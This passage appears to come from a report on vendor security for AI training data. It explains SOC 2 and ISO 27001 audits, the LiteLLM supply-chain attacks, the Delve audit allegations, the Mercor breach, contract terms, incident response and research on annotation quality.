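A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion backed by dozens of pages of detail, though people often call it a certificate. The vendor describes its system and lists its own controls, and the auditor judges whether those controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Two vendors with quite different controls can therefore both get clean reports.

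The criteria fall into five categories:

- **Security:** protection against unauthorized access. This is the only compulsory category.
- **Availability:** whether the system runs when the vendor promised it would.
- **Processing integrity:** whether it processes data completely and accurately.
- **Confidentiality:** how the vendor protects and disposes of information it has agreed to keep confidential.
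- **Privacy:** how it collects, uses and deletes personal information.

A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. LLM Gateway, which has its own Type II report to promote, says many large businesses won't give a vendor access to live data without one. A lab should want one too, because a vendor can get its controls in order for one day much more easily than it can keep them working for six months.

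Suppose a lab is considering an imaginary vendor, Tallow Data, which sends its Type II report in October.

| Part of the report | What Tallow's contains | What the lab should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Clean, for January 1 to June 30 | Nobody has tested the last three months |
| Categories | Security and availability | Confidentiality is missing |
| System | The labeling platform and its database | Shared documents and chat are outside the scope |
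| Outside providers | A cloud host and an identity-checking company, both excluded | The auditor tested neither |
| Exceptions | 2 of 25 sampled leavers kept access for over a week | The problem may be much larger |
| Customer's controls | The client tells Tallow when a worker should lose access | If the lab doesn't do this, perhaps nobody will |

The audit's scope matters most. Tallow's guidelines are in shared documents, so the auditor may never have looked at the material the lab most wants to protect. Tallow could provide a letter saying that nothing important has changed since June, but the auditor doesn't check such letters.

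Exceptions are cases in which a control failed a test. An auditor can still give a clean opinion if other controls make up for the failure. Suppose 3,000 workers left during the period, and an auditor checks a random sample of 25 and finds that two kept their access. That is a failure rate of 8%, which would mean 240 people overall, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%, or about 30 to 780 people. A sample can also miss a problem completely. If 2% of leavers kept their access, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 60% of the time.

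The last row of the table lists complementary user entity controls, the things a customer has to do for the vendor's controls to work. A lab should assign each one to a named member of staff before the project starts.

### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages security. The company identifies its risks, chooses controls for them and keeps reviewing both. A certification body first reads the company's documents, then checks whether people follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits at least once a year.

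The current edition, ISO 27001:2022, has an annex of 93 controls. A company can leave out any it doesn't need, but must explain why in a document called the Statement of Applicability. The certificate is usually a page or two long, so a lab should ask for that statement as well. It should also check which offices and services the certificate covers. Certificates under the 2013 edition stopped being valid at the end of October 2025.

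These controls bear most directly on data work:

| Control | What the company has to do | What to ask a data vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers (5.19 to 5.22) | Agree on security terms with suppliers and monitor them | Which companies recruit, pay or monitor your workers? |
| Confidentiality agreements (6.6) | Have staff and others sign suitable agreements | Does everyone sign before seeing any guidelines? |
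| Remote working (6.7) | Protect information that people handle away from its premises | What can a worker save on a home computer? |
| Data leakage prevention (8.12) | Apply measures to systems and devices that hold or send sensitive information | Who gets an alert when a file becomes public? |

The standard leaves the choice of measures to the vendor. For remote working, one vendor might give everyone a virtual desktop, and another might rely mainly on a written rule against saving files. Both could hold valid certificates if their auditors accepted their risk assessments.

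### Three failures a clean audit could miss

An auditor would probably not have caught open documents at Tallow. The shared documents are outside the scope of its SOC 2 report, and including them might not have helped. Suppose Tallow's control requires managers to review access to confidential files every quarter. The auditor would ask for the records of two reviews and find both complete. But if the managers checked only the list of named users, they would have missed a file that anyone with the link could open. An auditor who checked the sharing settings directly would have caught it only if the file was in the sample and open that day.

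Shared worker accounts are even harder to catch. The auditor might pick 25 workers and find an identity document and a selfie for each. Those records would be genuine even if five of the workers had since rented out their accounts. Tallow might also describe its contractors as platform users rather than staff, and the auditor might then test background checks and security training only for Tallow's few hundred employees. A lab should check how the audit report defines "personnel".

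A poisoned software package can get past controls that are working properly. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, and stole passwords and keys from computers that installed them. Mercor was one of the companies affected. If Tallow scanned its software every week for known flaws, it would pass that part of the audit, but the scan would not detect a malicious package that nobody had yet reported. LiteLLM traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases.

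SOC 2 has a criterion for managing suppliers, CC9.2, and TechInformed notes that the AICPA has pointed auditors to it as a place to report failures in this area. But a company that downloads a free package often has no contract with the package's maker and may not count the maker as a supplier.

If Tallow had waited a day before installing any new version, it would have avoided the March packages and a third malicious version that was on PyPI for about two hours in October. Security fixes would also arrive a day late, so someone would need the authority to make exceptions. An auditor tests this control only if the vendor lists it, so a lab that wants it has to ask for it.

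The October attack on LiteLLM shows that a company can have a new audit report and a serious security weakness at the same time. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that on May 27 a file in one of the company's public code repositories exposed the master key to an experimental internal tool. Staff quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On September 8, 104 days after the key was exposed, the company published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, which said an independent auditor had validated the work. On October 10 an attacker used the key to get control of all the company's code repositories, and on October 21 the attacker released the malicious version. The security company Wiz estimated that this version was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked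 key allowed hackers to target users*.

This does not show that the auditor made a mistake. LiteLLM's announcement does not name the auditor or give the audit's scope or period. The period may have ended before May 27, or the experimental tool may have been outside the scope.

Controls can also change after an audit. LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from an account tied to a physical device in its office. It had relaxed that rule earlier in the week of the attack to allow more frequent releases, so the attacker could start a release with one stolen identity and approve it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker had an owner's access and could have removed the rule anyway. Even so, a customer could not have learned of the change from an audit report on an earlier period.

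### The Delve affair

In March 2026 a public dispute began over whether some companies' audits had been genuine. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Delve, which sells software to prepare companies for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, had reached a $300 million valuation. According to the article, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the start-up of giving customers made-up evidence of board meetings and tests. The writer also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks.

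The accusations drew on a spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports, which Delve had allegedly left open to the public. The State of the Threat, a security newsletter, relays the claim that 493 of 494 reports used the same standard text, with only the client's name and logo changed.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. Delve says it does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It describes the ready-made minutes and policies as templates that customers are responsible for correcting, and says reports resemble each other because they follow the same standards.

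Delve's reply is a reasonable explanation for the similar wording, since two genuine reports on password rules could easily share whole paragraphs. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes a more serious allegation, that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. Delve's reply is less convincing here, because a template can legitimately describe a test but not give its result. Even if the drafts did contain results that early, that alone wouldn't show that the auditors signed them without doing the tests.

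DeepDelver's account of their own company suggests that customers can share the blame. The company knew Delve's standard policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. It had negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break into a system) included.

Within days of denying the claims, Delve offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. The Tech reports that on April 3 Delve's founders called the posts part of a "coordinated smear campaign". A day later its chief executive apologized for gaps during rapid growth and announced a new network of auditors, according to Infinity Compliance, a trade newsletter. Y Combinator, the start-up program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 clients named in the post. A handful replied,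 and none of them stood by Delve. This shows that Delve had lost the confidence of people who knew it, but none of it is a finding of fraud.

According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Shortly after the March attack, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek new certification with Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. The notice did not mention Delve.

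The affair then became part of a lawsuit over the break-in at Mercor. ComplianceHub describes an amended complaint, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, filed in a federal court in Texas on April 5, 2026, against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's owner, Berrie AI. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports, and that LiteLLM displayed certificates obtained through Delve to users such as Mercor. Mercor was not a Delve customer. When ComplianceHub described the case that April, no court had found any defendant liable.

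Even if every allegation about Delve is true, the plaintiffs may have trouble showing that false certificates caused the break-in. LiteLLM blamed the damage in March partly on permanent release passwords and a scanner that updated itself automatically. A careful auditor might have objected to both. But an attacker got into LiteLLM again about a month after it announced a new report from an independent auditor. This is only one case, but it suggests that a genuine audit might not have prevented the first attack either.

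A lab can check that an audit was real in several simple ways. ComplianceHub recommends reading the whole report, confirming the auditor's credentials separately, and being suspicious of a vendor that got several certifications in under 60 days for less than $15,000. The lab can also ask the auditor whether it issued the report, using contact details from the licensing authority rather than the report itself. It can look up many ISO 27001 certificates in IAF CertSearch, a public database. A Type II report signed before the end of the period it covers is an obvious warning sign.

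### Terms to put in the contract

A contract can require measures that no certificate covers, and it gives the lab a legal claim if the vendor fails to take them. If the work involves personal data covered by EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires some of these terms, including audits, control over subcontractors, and deletion or return of the data. The lab has to negotiate such terms itself for rubrics and unreleased models' answers.

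**Audit rights.** Vendors often offer a SOC 2 report in place of an inspection. That is reasonable for a routine yearly check, but the lab should keep the right to inspect after an incident. It should also keep the right to see sharing settings and access logs as well as policies. The contract should let an outside auditor examine records that would reveal the vendor's other clients.

**Subcontractors.** The vendor should list every company that handles the lab's material and get the lab's approval before adding another. The list should include recruiters, identity checkers and makers of monitoring software, which may take screenshots that show the project. These companies should accept the same duties as the vendor. Free software packages need a separate term because their developers have no contract with the vendor. The vendor could promise to keep an inventory of the packages it uses and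 to wait before installing new versions.

**Reporting incidents.** The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of hours. A vendor that must report "within 24 hours of confirming a breach" can investigate for weeks first, so the lab should ask for notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion. Delays also add up along the supply chain. If a software supplier, a vendor and the vendor's subcontractor each take 72 hours to pass on a warning, the lab hears nine days after the supplier found out. Martin reports that in October an attacker was testing stolen cloud passwords within about four and a half hours of the malicious release. Even a 24-hour deadline would be too late to stop that, but the lab could still change passwords and pause work before the attacker got much further.

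The contract should set a deadline for deleting project data, such as 30 days after the project ends, and cover backups, trainers' notes and monitoring screenshots as well as the original files. The vendor needs to keep records of hours and pay in case of a dispute, but those records rarely need to include prompts or model answers. A lab can't fully verify deletion, but it can at least ask the vendor to search for a few distinctive phrases from the guidelines while the lab watches.

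**Liability.** Vendors usually cap their liability, often at a year's fees, and labs often negotiate a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality. The vendor may not have enough money to pay up to that cap, especially if one breach affects several clients. Suppose ten labs each pay a vendor $3 million a year and can each claim up to three times that amount. A break-in affecting all ten could produce claims of $90 million. If the vendor has $20 million of insurance and little else, each lab would get about $2 million. The lab should ask for proof of insurance and treat the liability term mostly as an incentive for the vendor to be careful.

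A vendor shouldn't be able to pass these costs on to its workers. Claru AI's contract, for example, puts no limit on what a worker might owe. A lab could require the vendor to hold workers liable only for harm they cause deliberately or through serious carelessness, as in the narrow NDA proposed earlier.

### Stronger evidence than a certificate

The lab could test the vendor's access controls itself instead of relying on the vendor to do it. It would open a few worker accounts, telling the vendor's senior management but not its project managers. The testers would check whether they could read guidelines before signing anything, log in without a second proof of identity, open another team's files, or use old links after leaving.

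Security testing could confirm or rule out some of what people suing Mercor have alleged. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a separate suit, which claims that Mercor did not limit access to personal information, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. According to ComplianceHub, the suit also alleges that Mercor lacked encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in. Mercor declined to comment on the suits. A tester could check for multi-factor authentication within minutes, but would need the vendor's cooperation to check encryption or monitoring.

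The lab can also plant bait, such as a fake password that is stored where only an intruder would look and triggers an alert when someone tries it. The attacker in LiteLLM's October incident collected keys and tried to get into other internal systems. If one of those keys had been bait, LiteLLM might have learned of the attack during the 11 days before the malicious release. A fake page of guidelines could trigger an alert when someone opens it, though curious workers would set off some false alarms.

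The nightly search for open files suggested earlier could also look for accounts still active after their owners had left and exposed keys that still worked. The attacker used LiteLLM's forgotten key 136 days after its exposure, but a nightly check could have found it after one day. The vendor could send the lab only the number of problems and how long each had lasted, which would reveal nothing about other clients. A dishonest vendor could fake these numbers, so the lab should compare them with what it finds using its test accounts.

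Unannounced audits help most with a vendor that tidies up before inspections. Suppose a vendor leaves files open during half the weeks of the year but always closes them before a planned visit. A planned audit will never find the open files, but one surprise audit in a random week has a 50% chance of finding them, and four have a 94% chance. Surprise audits don't require travel, because an auditor could give two hours' notice and ask a manager to share a screen. Vendors may reasonably object to the disruption and to the risk of exposing other clients' work. Several labs that use the same vendor could reduce both problems by paying one outside auditor to check for all of them.

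The controls a lab needs depend on what data it sends. For ordinary cooking questions, a current Type II report and one test account are probably enough. Real users' conversations justify nightly checks and surprise audits, and a lab should not send these conversations to a vendor that refuses both.

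## Responding when a vendor is breached

A lab can't get back material that an intruder has taken from a vendor's systems, but it can stop the intruder from taking more, find out what was taken, and replace whatever loses its value once outsiders have seen it. How fast it can do this depends mostly on records that the lab and the vendor made before the breach.

### Six steps and the records they need

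| Step | Lab | Vendor | Records that must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop access | Cuts the vendor's connections to its models and files | Disconnects affected machines without wiping them | Every account, key and shared folder that links the two companies |
| 2. Establish what the intruder took | Says which material would do most harm | Searches its logs for files the intruder opened or copied | Access logs that an intruder can't alter; an inventory of each client's files |
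| 3. Replace credentials | Issues new keys to its own systems | Changes every password and key that the affected machines could reach | A list of keys and what each one opens |
| 4. Decide which projects to pause | Pauses those that would send new material through affected systems | Says which systems each project uses | A map of projects and systems |
| 5. Tell people | Tells users if the intruder took their conversations | Tells clients and workers | Contact details and legal deadlines, with a copy outside the vendor's systems |
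| 6. Replace spoiled material | Chooses what to replace | Finds people to write it | A register of test questions, where each is stored and who has seen it |

The vendor should keep the affected machines intact because they may hold the only trace of what the intruder did. It should shut the intruder out before changing passwords, or the intruder may copy the new ones. When it replaces credentials, it should start with keys that can create other keys.

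Logs are the record most likely to be missing. If a vendor keeps them for 30 days and finds an intrusion that began 45 days ago, it can't tell what the intruder did in the first 15 days. The lab then has to assume that the intruder copied everything they could access. Keeping logs for longer is cheap. If 30,000 workers each open 100 items a day and each log entry takes 200 bytes, a year of logs takes about 220 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

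A lab can test these records before a breach. It could name one file and one key, and give the vendor four hours to list everyone who has opened the file and everything the key unlocks.

### Six days inside Mercor

The March 2026 break-in at Mercor began with the poisoned LiteLLM package described earlier. The Next Web identified the malicious versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. A company with a current inventory of its software could have searched for those versions and found the affected machines within minutes.

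According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data. SecurityWeek reported that Lapsus$, a group that extorts companies by threatening to publish their data, put Mercor on its leak site on March 30 and offered the data at auction. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, and it credits its security team with finding the intrusion. It has not said on which day, so it is unclear whether the team found the intrusion before the listing appeared.

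Mercor confirmed the incident on March 31 and emailed its staff about it that day. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, described Mercor as the first organization to acknowledge being hit by this series of attacks. Other companies that had installed the package may have been slower to find out, or less willing to admit it.

In *Update on Mercor security incident*, published on June 25, Mercor (2026) told customers that its changes included an audit of all its outside software, regular replacement of every credential, tighter network controls, continuing penetration tests and round-the-clock monitoring. These are sensible responses to an attack that stole passwords through outside software.

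### What four terabytes might contain

Lapsus$ claimed to have more than 4 terabytes of data. A complaint summarized by Hausfeld cites reports that break this down into about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidates' records. Taking that much in six days would mean copying about 60 megabits a second continuously. An alert on unusual outgoing traffic might have detected this, but the transfer might not have stood out at a company that handles interview videos all day.

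The total amount of data stolen is a very poor measure of any one lab's exposure. Suppose a project has 20,000 prompts and rubrics of 5 kilobytes each. Together they take up 100 megabytes, or 1/40,000 of 4 terabytes. An intruder could copy everything the lab cares about in a few seconds, and a 4-terabyte theft could be all video and include none of that material.

The attackers later shared samples. Social Media Today, citing TechCrunch, described them as Slack data, ticketing information and videos that allegedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI. The Slack data would worry a lab most, because workers ask about difficult cases in project channels and managers answer there. Those messages may reveal much of the guidelines even if the guidelines are stored elsewhere.

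Mercor has confirmed less than the attackers claimed. It said the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, but gave no number. According to ClaimDepot, a class action filed on April 1 alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. That would be about 0.8% of five million, so both descriptions could be true.

Mercor also described the effect on customers' information as very limited, because many customers run projects on their own platforms. If Mercor is right, this is a good argument for hosting a project on the lab's own system, despite the extra work of managing access. Some copies of the lab's information would still reach the vendor through chat messages and monitoring screenshots. Mercor gave each customer the findings specific to that customer, so the labs probably know much more than the public does.

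### Meta stopped and OpenAI carried on

WIRED first reported that Meta had paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other outlets repeated the news, including TechRepublic in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause and an investigation to The Wall Street Journal, whose article the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted. Benzinga, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data.

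A lab could be right either to pause work with a breached vendor or to continue. A pause protects only material that the lab has not yet sent. If a lab has sent equal amounts each week for 50 weeks, one more week adds 2% to what an intruder could take. That risk may be acceptable on a project about chemistry questions, but it would be a poor one if the next batch contained answers from an unreleased model or if the vendor couldn't yet say whether the intruder was gone. A lab has less reason to pause if the workers use its own platform and it has replaced their logins.

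The pause cost contractors their income. WIRED reported that people on Meta's Chordus project could not log hours and that nobody told them why. Mercor could have told them, without naming Meta, that the project had stopped because of the security incident and when to expect an update. It may have wanted to protect the investigation or its client's privacy, but the incident was already public.

A lab could also agree in advance to cover part of contractors' pay during a pause. For 300 contractors who work 30 hours a week at $50 an hour, half pay for two weeks would cost $450,000. This is a lot for a small project, but without it, contractors who had no part in the breach would be the first to lose money from it.

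Workers whose data the intruder took waited longer for an explanation. ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients among them, says Mercor began emailing contractors around March 31, while Mercor's letter dates the first email to early April. On June 25, 87 days after the intruder lost access, Mercor sent the letter telling people which of their own data was affected. It offered two years of free credit monitoring to those who enrolled by October 1. It also incorrectly described LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool".

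Mercor said the review took time because it wanted to be accurate. Since January 2026, California has generally required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach of their personal information, but it allows delay if a company needs time to determine the breach's scope. A court would have to decide whether 87 days fits that exception. A vendor can shorten the wait by recording whose data each folder holds, so that it doesn't have to open millions of files to find out.

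### What the lab should replace

Test questions are the clearest case for replacement because even the lab's own models may train on them if they end up on the web. A lab with a good register can replace only the questions that were in affected systems. Rewriting 1,000 questions would cost $340,000 if each took four hours at $85 an hour. If the lab can tell from its register that the intruder could reach only 300, the cost would be $102,000.

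The old questions are still useful for finding out who has trained on them. Suppose a model built before the breach scores 40% on both the old questions and the new ones, which suggests the two sets are equally hard. A later model scores 62% on the old set and 50% on the new. With 400 questions in each set, chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the later model was probably trained on the old questions.

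Replacing leaked rubrics usually achieves nothing, because a rival that has them will keep them and the lab would pay twice for the same work. But a rubric that scores a private test is worth replacing, because a developer could train a model to satisfy its criteria without making it any better at the job.

If safety guidelines leak, the lab should give them to a few red-teamers and see whether knowing the rules makes it easier to get harmful answers. If it does, the lab should change the model's behavior, and perhaps the rules too. This work is more urgent if red-teaming records leak. Users' conversations can't be replaced, so the lab can only tell the users and help them deal with the consequences.

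None of the coverage discussed here names a rival that obtained Mercor's data or benefited from it, but this is only weak evidence that none did. A buyer at a criminal auction would be unlikely to announce the purchase, and a lab that read a competitor's rubrics and wrote similar ones would leave almost no trace. A lab could test rivals' public models on old and new questions and compare the results, but it would have to send the new questions to those rivals. The comparison could detect training on the questions but would not show whether a rival had studied the guidelines.

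### The contractors' lawsuits

The Wall Street Journal reported that contractors had filed at least seven class actions within about three weeks of Mercor confirming the breach. According to PYMNTS, they allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. *Ananthula v. Mercor*, which Hausfeld and another firm filed on April 21, alleges that it also exposed background checks and tax and banking details.

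Some claims concern what Mercor did with the data before the breach. The plaintiffs in *Ananthula* allege that Mercor used automated scores and clients' review tools to build profiles of workers, and that workers had no meaningful way to see, correct or challenge those profiles. Other allegations are that Mercor trained AI on candidates' interviews and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. If the last allegation is true, a system meant to protect labs' secrets was also passing other companies' material to labs.

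Mercor has said it will "strongly dispute the speculative claims", and The Jerusalem Post reports that the company says it complies with all relevant laws.

It is unclear how far the breach cases have progressed, and many of the claims may never reach a public trial. According to ClaimsHero, Mercor's agreement with workers sends disputes to JAMS, a private arbitration service. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June Mercor asked a federal judge in Texas to send a separate suit over contractors' employment status to arbitration. If Mercor makes the same request in the breach cases and wins, workers would have to bring their claims one at a time and in private, and the public might never learn exactly what the intruder took. Applicants who never signed the agreement might have a better chance of staying in court.

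### Security checks as a source of sensitive data

Whatever the courts decide, the allegations show that the controls themselves create a risk, because the selfie videos, identity documents and screenshots that vendors collect as safeguards are worth stealing. By the attackers' figures, videos and identity checks made up about 72% of what they stole. Workers can't change their faces after a breach the way they can change a password. The stolen material might also help someone open accounts at other vendors in the workers' names, which would defeat the purpose of collecting it.

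Mercor also holds data on many more people than it employs at any time. It has nearly five million registered experts, but about 30,000 work on its platform each week. Many of the others may only have applied.

The simplest remedy is for the vendor to delete recordings and screenshots it no longer needs. Once a worker has passed an identity check, the vendor could record the date and outcome, then delete the video a month later. If 2,000 people a day recorded interviews or selfies, an intruder would find about 60,000 recordings under that rule, compared with 2.2 million if the vendor had kept everything for three years. The vendor could delete screenshots once it has paid for the hours they document and the time for disputes has passed.

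Deleting all face data makes some fraud harder to catch, because the vendor can't recognize a removed worker who applies again under another name. It could keep face data only for people it removed for serious misconduct, in a separate system, and delete it after a year or two. People who lost an appeal would bear more of the risk from a breach than others, so the vendor would need to be fairly sure of its decisions. The improvements Mercor announced in June do not include keeping less data about workers.

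### Mercor's business after the breach

Meta does not seem to have returned to Mercor. According to 茄子, their work together had not resumed by July 22, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, also treated Meta as a lost customer. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended the work as part of its security review. However, Mercor wrote in its June update that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which is consistent with these reports only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. It is unclear whether Meta has since returned.

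Mercor still grew quickly. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. Some reports wrongly describe the 70% as growth over the first half of 2025, which greatly understates the rise.

Nearly half of those six months came before the breach, so later figures are better evidence. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that Mercor's chief executive said annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. That is about $167 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million over the half-year. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October. On November 10 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million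 at a $20 billion valuation, twice its valuation of a year earlier.

The breach may still have cost Mercor a good deal. Nobody has published Meta's share of Mercor's revenue. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was $760 million at the end of 2025. If Meta accounted for 10% of that, losing it would cost Mercor $76 million a year. That loss would be hard to see in Mercor's total revenue, because the annualized figure rose by more than $1.2 billion by June. Mercor will also have paid for investigators, lawyers and credit monitoring.

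Other labs probably stayed because they needed the experts and had few safer places to find them. Meta owns a large part of Scale AI, and Surge AI had left its own files open. Fear of losing business may not be enough to make vendors careful if a vendor can lose several terabytes of data and double its valuation within the year. But Mercor depends on AI model developers for most of its revenue. If a few of the largest developers jointly insisted on longer logs and faster deletion of workers' data, Mercor would have trouble refusing.

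## What the controls cost in output and data quality

Most confidentiality controls slow workers down, withhold information that would help them, or put them off taking the job. Keeping longer logs and deleting old recordings are exceptions that hardly affect workers. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of these effects on a lab's expert projects. Scale AI's sudden lockdown of its documents could have provided one, but there are no output figures for it. The best evidence comes from simpler labeling tasks, mostly with images, and some of it may not apply to a lawyer writing rubrics.

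### Motivation

The strongest study is a field experiment on telling workers what a task is for. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. They thanked the first group and told them they were marking tumor cells to help researchers. They told the second group only to mark "objects of interest". The third group got the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that their work would not be kept. Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image.

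| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled at least five images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average pay per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Knowing the purpose made people do more work but not clearly better work. Multiplying the share of recruits who labeled anything by the average number of images they labeled gives 5.7 images per recruit for those told the purpose and 4.7 for those not told, a difference of about 23%. In the main analysis, the effect of knowing the purpose on accuracy was 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while telling workers that their labels would be discarded cut accuracy by 7.2 points.

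A vendor that hides the purpose of an expert project should expect a smaller loss. Chandler and Kapelner measured how long people chose to continue as their pay fell, whereas a contractor working 20 hours a week at a fixed rate has less reason to stop early. Hiding the purpose might make more contractors quit rather than reduce how much they do per hour. The lower hourly pay in the first group isn't much of a saving. The difference was not statistically significant, and people who labeled more images earned less per hour partly because the later images paid less.

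The first group got thanks as well as an explanation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Few purposes are also as appealing as cancer research. Katya, the writer who joined Mercor, had lost her previous work to ChatGPT and found it depressing to be asked to train a model to do the same job, 凤凰网 reports. She still enjoyed her first project because the work was interesting and the pay was good, though nobody told her the client or the purpose. For someone like her, a fuller explanation might have made the work less attractive. Kauffman stopped marking border crossings once the examples made the purpose fairly obvious.

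Chandler and Kapelner expect their results to apply to other short-term work but not easily to longer employment. Expert projects fall between the two. An experienced chemist may care more than a Mechanical Turk worker about what the questions are for, or may care less because writing a question that a model can't answer is satisfying enough. A vendor could test this by giving half of its new recruits a two-sentence description of the project's use and comparing how many in each half were still working a month later.

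### Errors that context would prevent

Workers who don't know what the data is for have to guess at cases that the guidelines don't cover. Suppose graders compare two answers about a drug dose, one full of warnings and the other short and technical. The first is probably better for a worried parent and the second for a hospital pharmacist. If the guidelines don't name the audience, the graders may split evenly, and the lab will lose a clear result it could have had.

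Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied such problems through 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They concentrated on three platforms operating in Venezuela and a vendor in Argentina they call Alamo. Alamo's workers said that knowing more about clients and their products would help them understand the work and do it better. Miceli and Posada did not measure how many errors the missing information caused.

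One of their cases does tie the difficulty directly to an NDA. A client was training software to recognize fake identity cards, and Alamo asked its workers for photographs of their own cards and their relatives'. Some were uneasy, and a manager had to convince them, "without revealing too much of the client's idea", that nobody would misuse the cards. A worker who is still uneasy after such a conversation might refuse or send a photograph too blurred to use for training.

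Many of the other errors in the study had little to do with secrecy. Venezuelan workers got instructions in English and relied on automatic translation. One worker lost marks for confusing parts of a bathroom whose American names she didn't know. Another set of instructions had a label for pedestrians sitting on the ground but at first none for people lying there. A translation and a better list of labels would have helped these workers without revealing anything important, while knowing the client's name would not have helped them.

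Instructions can't settle every hard case, because the detail a worker needs is sometimes the one the lab most wants to hide. On Meta's Chordus project, a worker who knew that the model had to check its answers against several sources would write better prompts, but would also know what Meta was working on. Meta could give that explanation only to people on the project and leave out its own name and schedule. If workers can't do the task properly without knowing its aim, hiding the aim protects the secret but lowers the quality of the data.

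Some projects don't have this problem because the lab wants workers to use their own judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a 2026 paper on how labs use people's ratings to train models, describes research published in 2022 in which Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that varied judgments would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Disagreement between two such workers isn't necessarily an error, so giving them extra context could even reduce the variety that the lab was paying for.

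### Questions that don't reach anyone who can answer

When vendors divide projects and hide clients, workers usually can't take their questions to the person who wrote the rule. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 industry experts, mostly from annotation companies, and 12 people whose work relied on labeled data. The annotators took problems to a quality checker or team leader, who passed on only what the team couldn't solve. The client's reply came back through the same chain.

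A client rejected one team's labels of roadside grass because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, although the original guidelines hadn't asked for this. An annotator on the team knew that the labels were for self-driving cars and argued that the distinction was pointless where a fence kept the car away from the verge. His superiors dismissed this as laziness. He may have been wrong about what the client needed, but nobody seems to have explained why. Knowing the purpose of the labels didn't help him because he couldn't discuss it with the client.

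Waiting for a client to answer a question can cost as much as working on slow computers. If 1,000 workers each complete ten tasks a day and an unclear rule affects 4% of the tasks, 400 tasks a day are in doubt. The vendor has 400 tasks to recheck if the client replies after one day, and 3,200 if it replies after eight. At $20 a task, the extra seven days put another $56,000 of work in doubt. Delays of that length are plausible. At one of Alamo's workshops, a worker said that gathering the information to update a project document often took weeks because it was spread across several teams.

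Workers who can't get answers through official channels ask each other. Wang and colleagues found that annotators commonly set up WhatsApp groups for work, even though most of their companies prohibited this and company laptops blocked unapproved websites. Miceli and Posada describe Venezuelan workers who warned each other about faulty tasks on Facebook and wrote Spanish guides to difficult ones. Some workers shared these guides with the two researchers, who also found other instructions online. Sharing this help solved a real problem for the workers, but it also put clients' rules where outsiders could read them. A vendor that makes it too hard to ask questions may therefore get more leaks as well as more errors.

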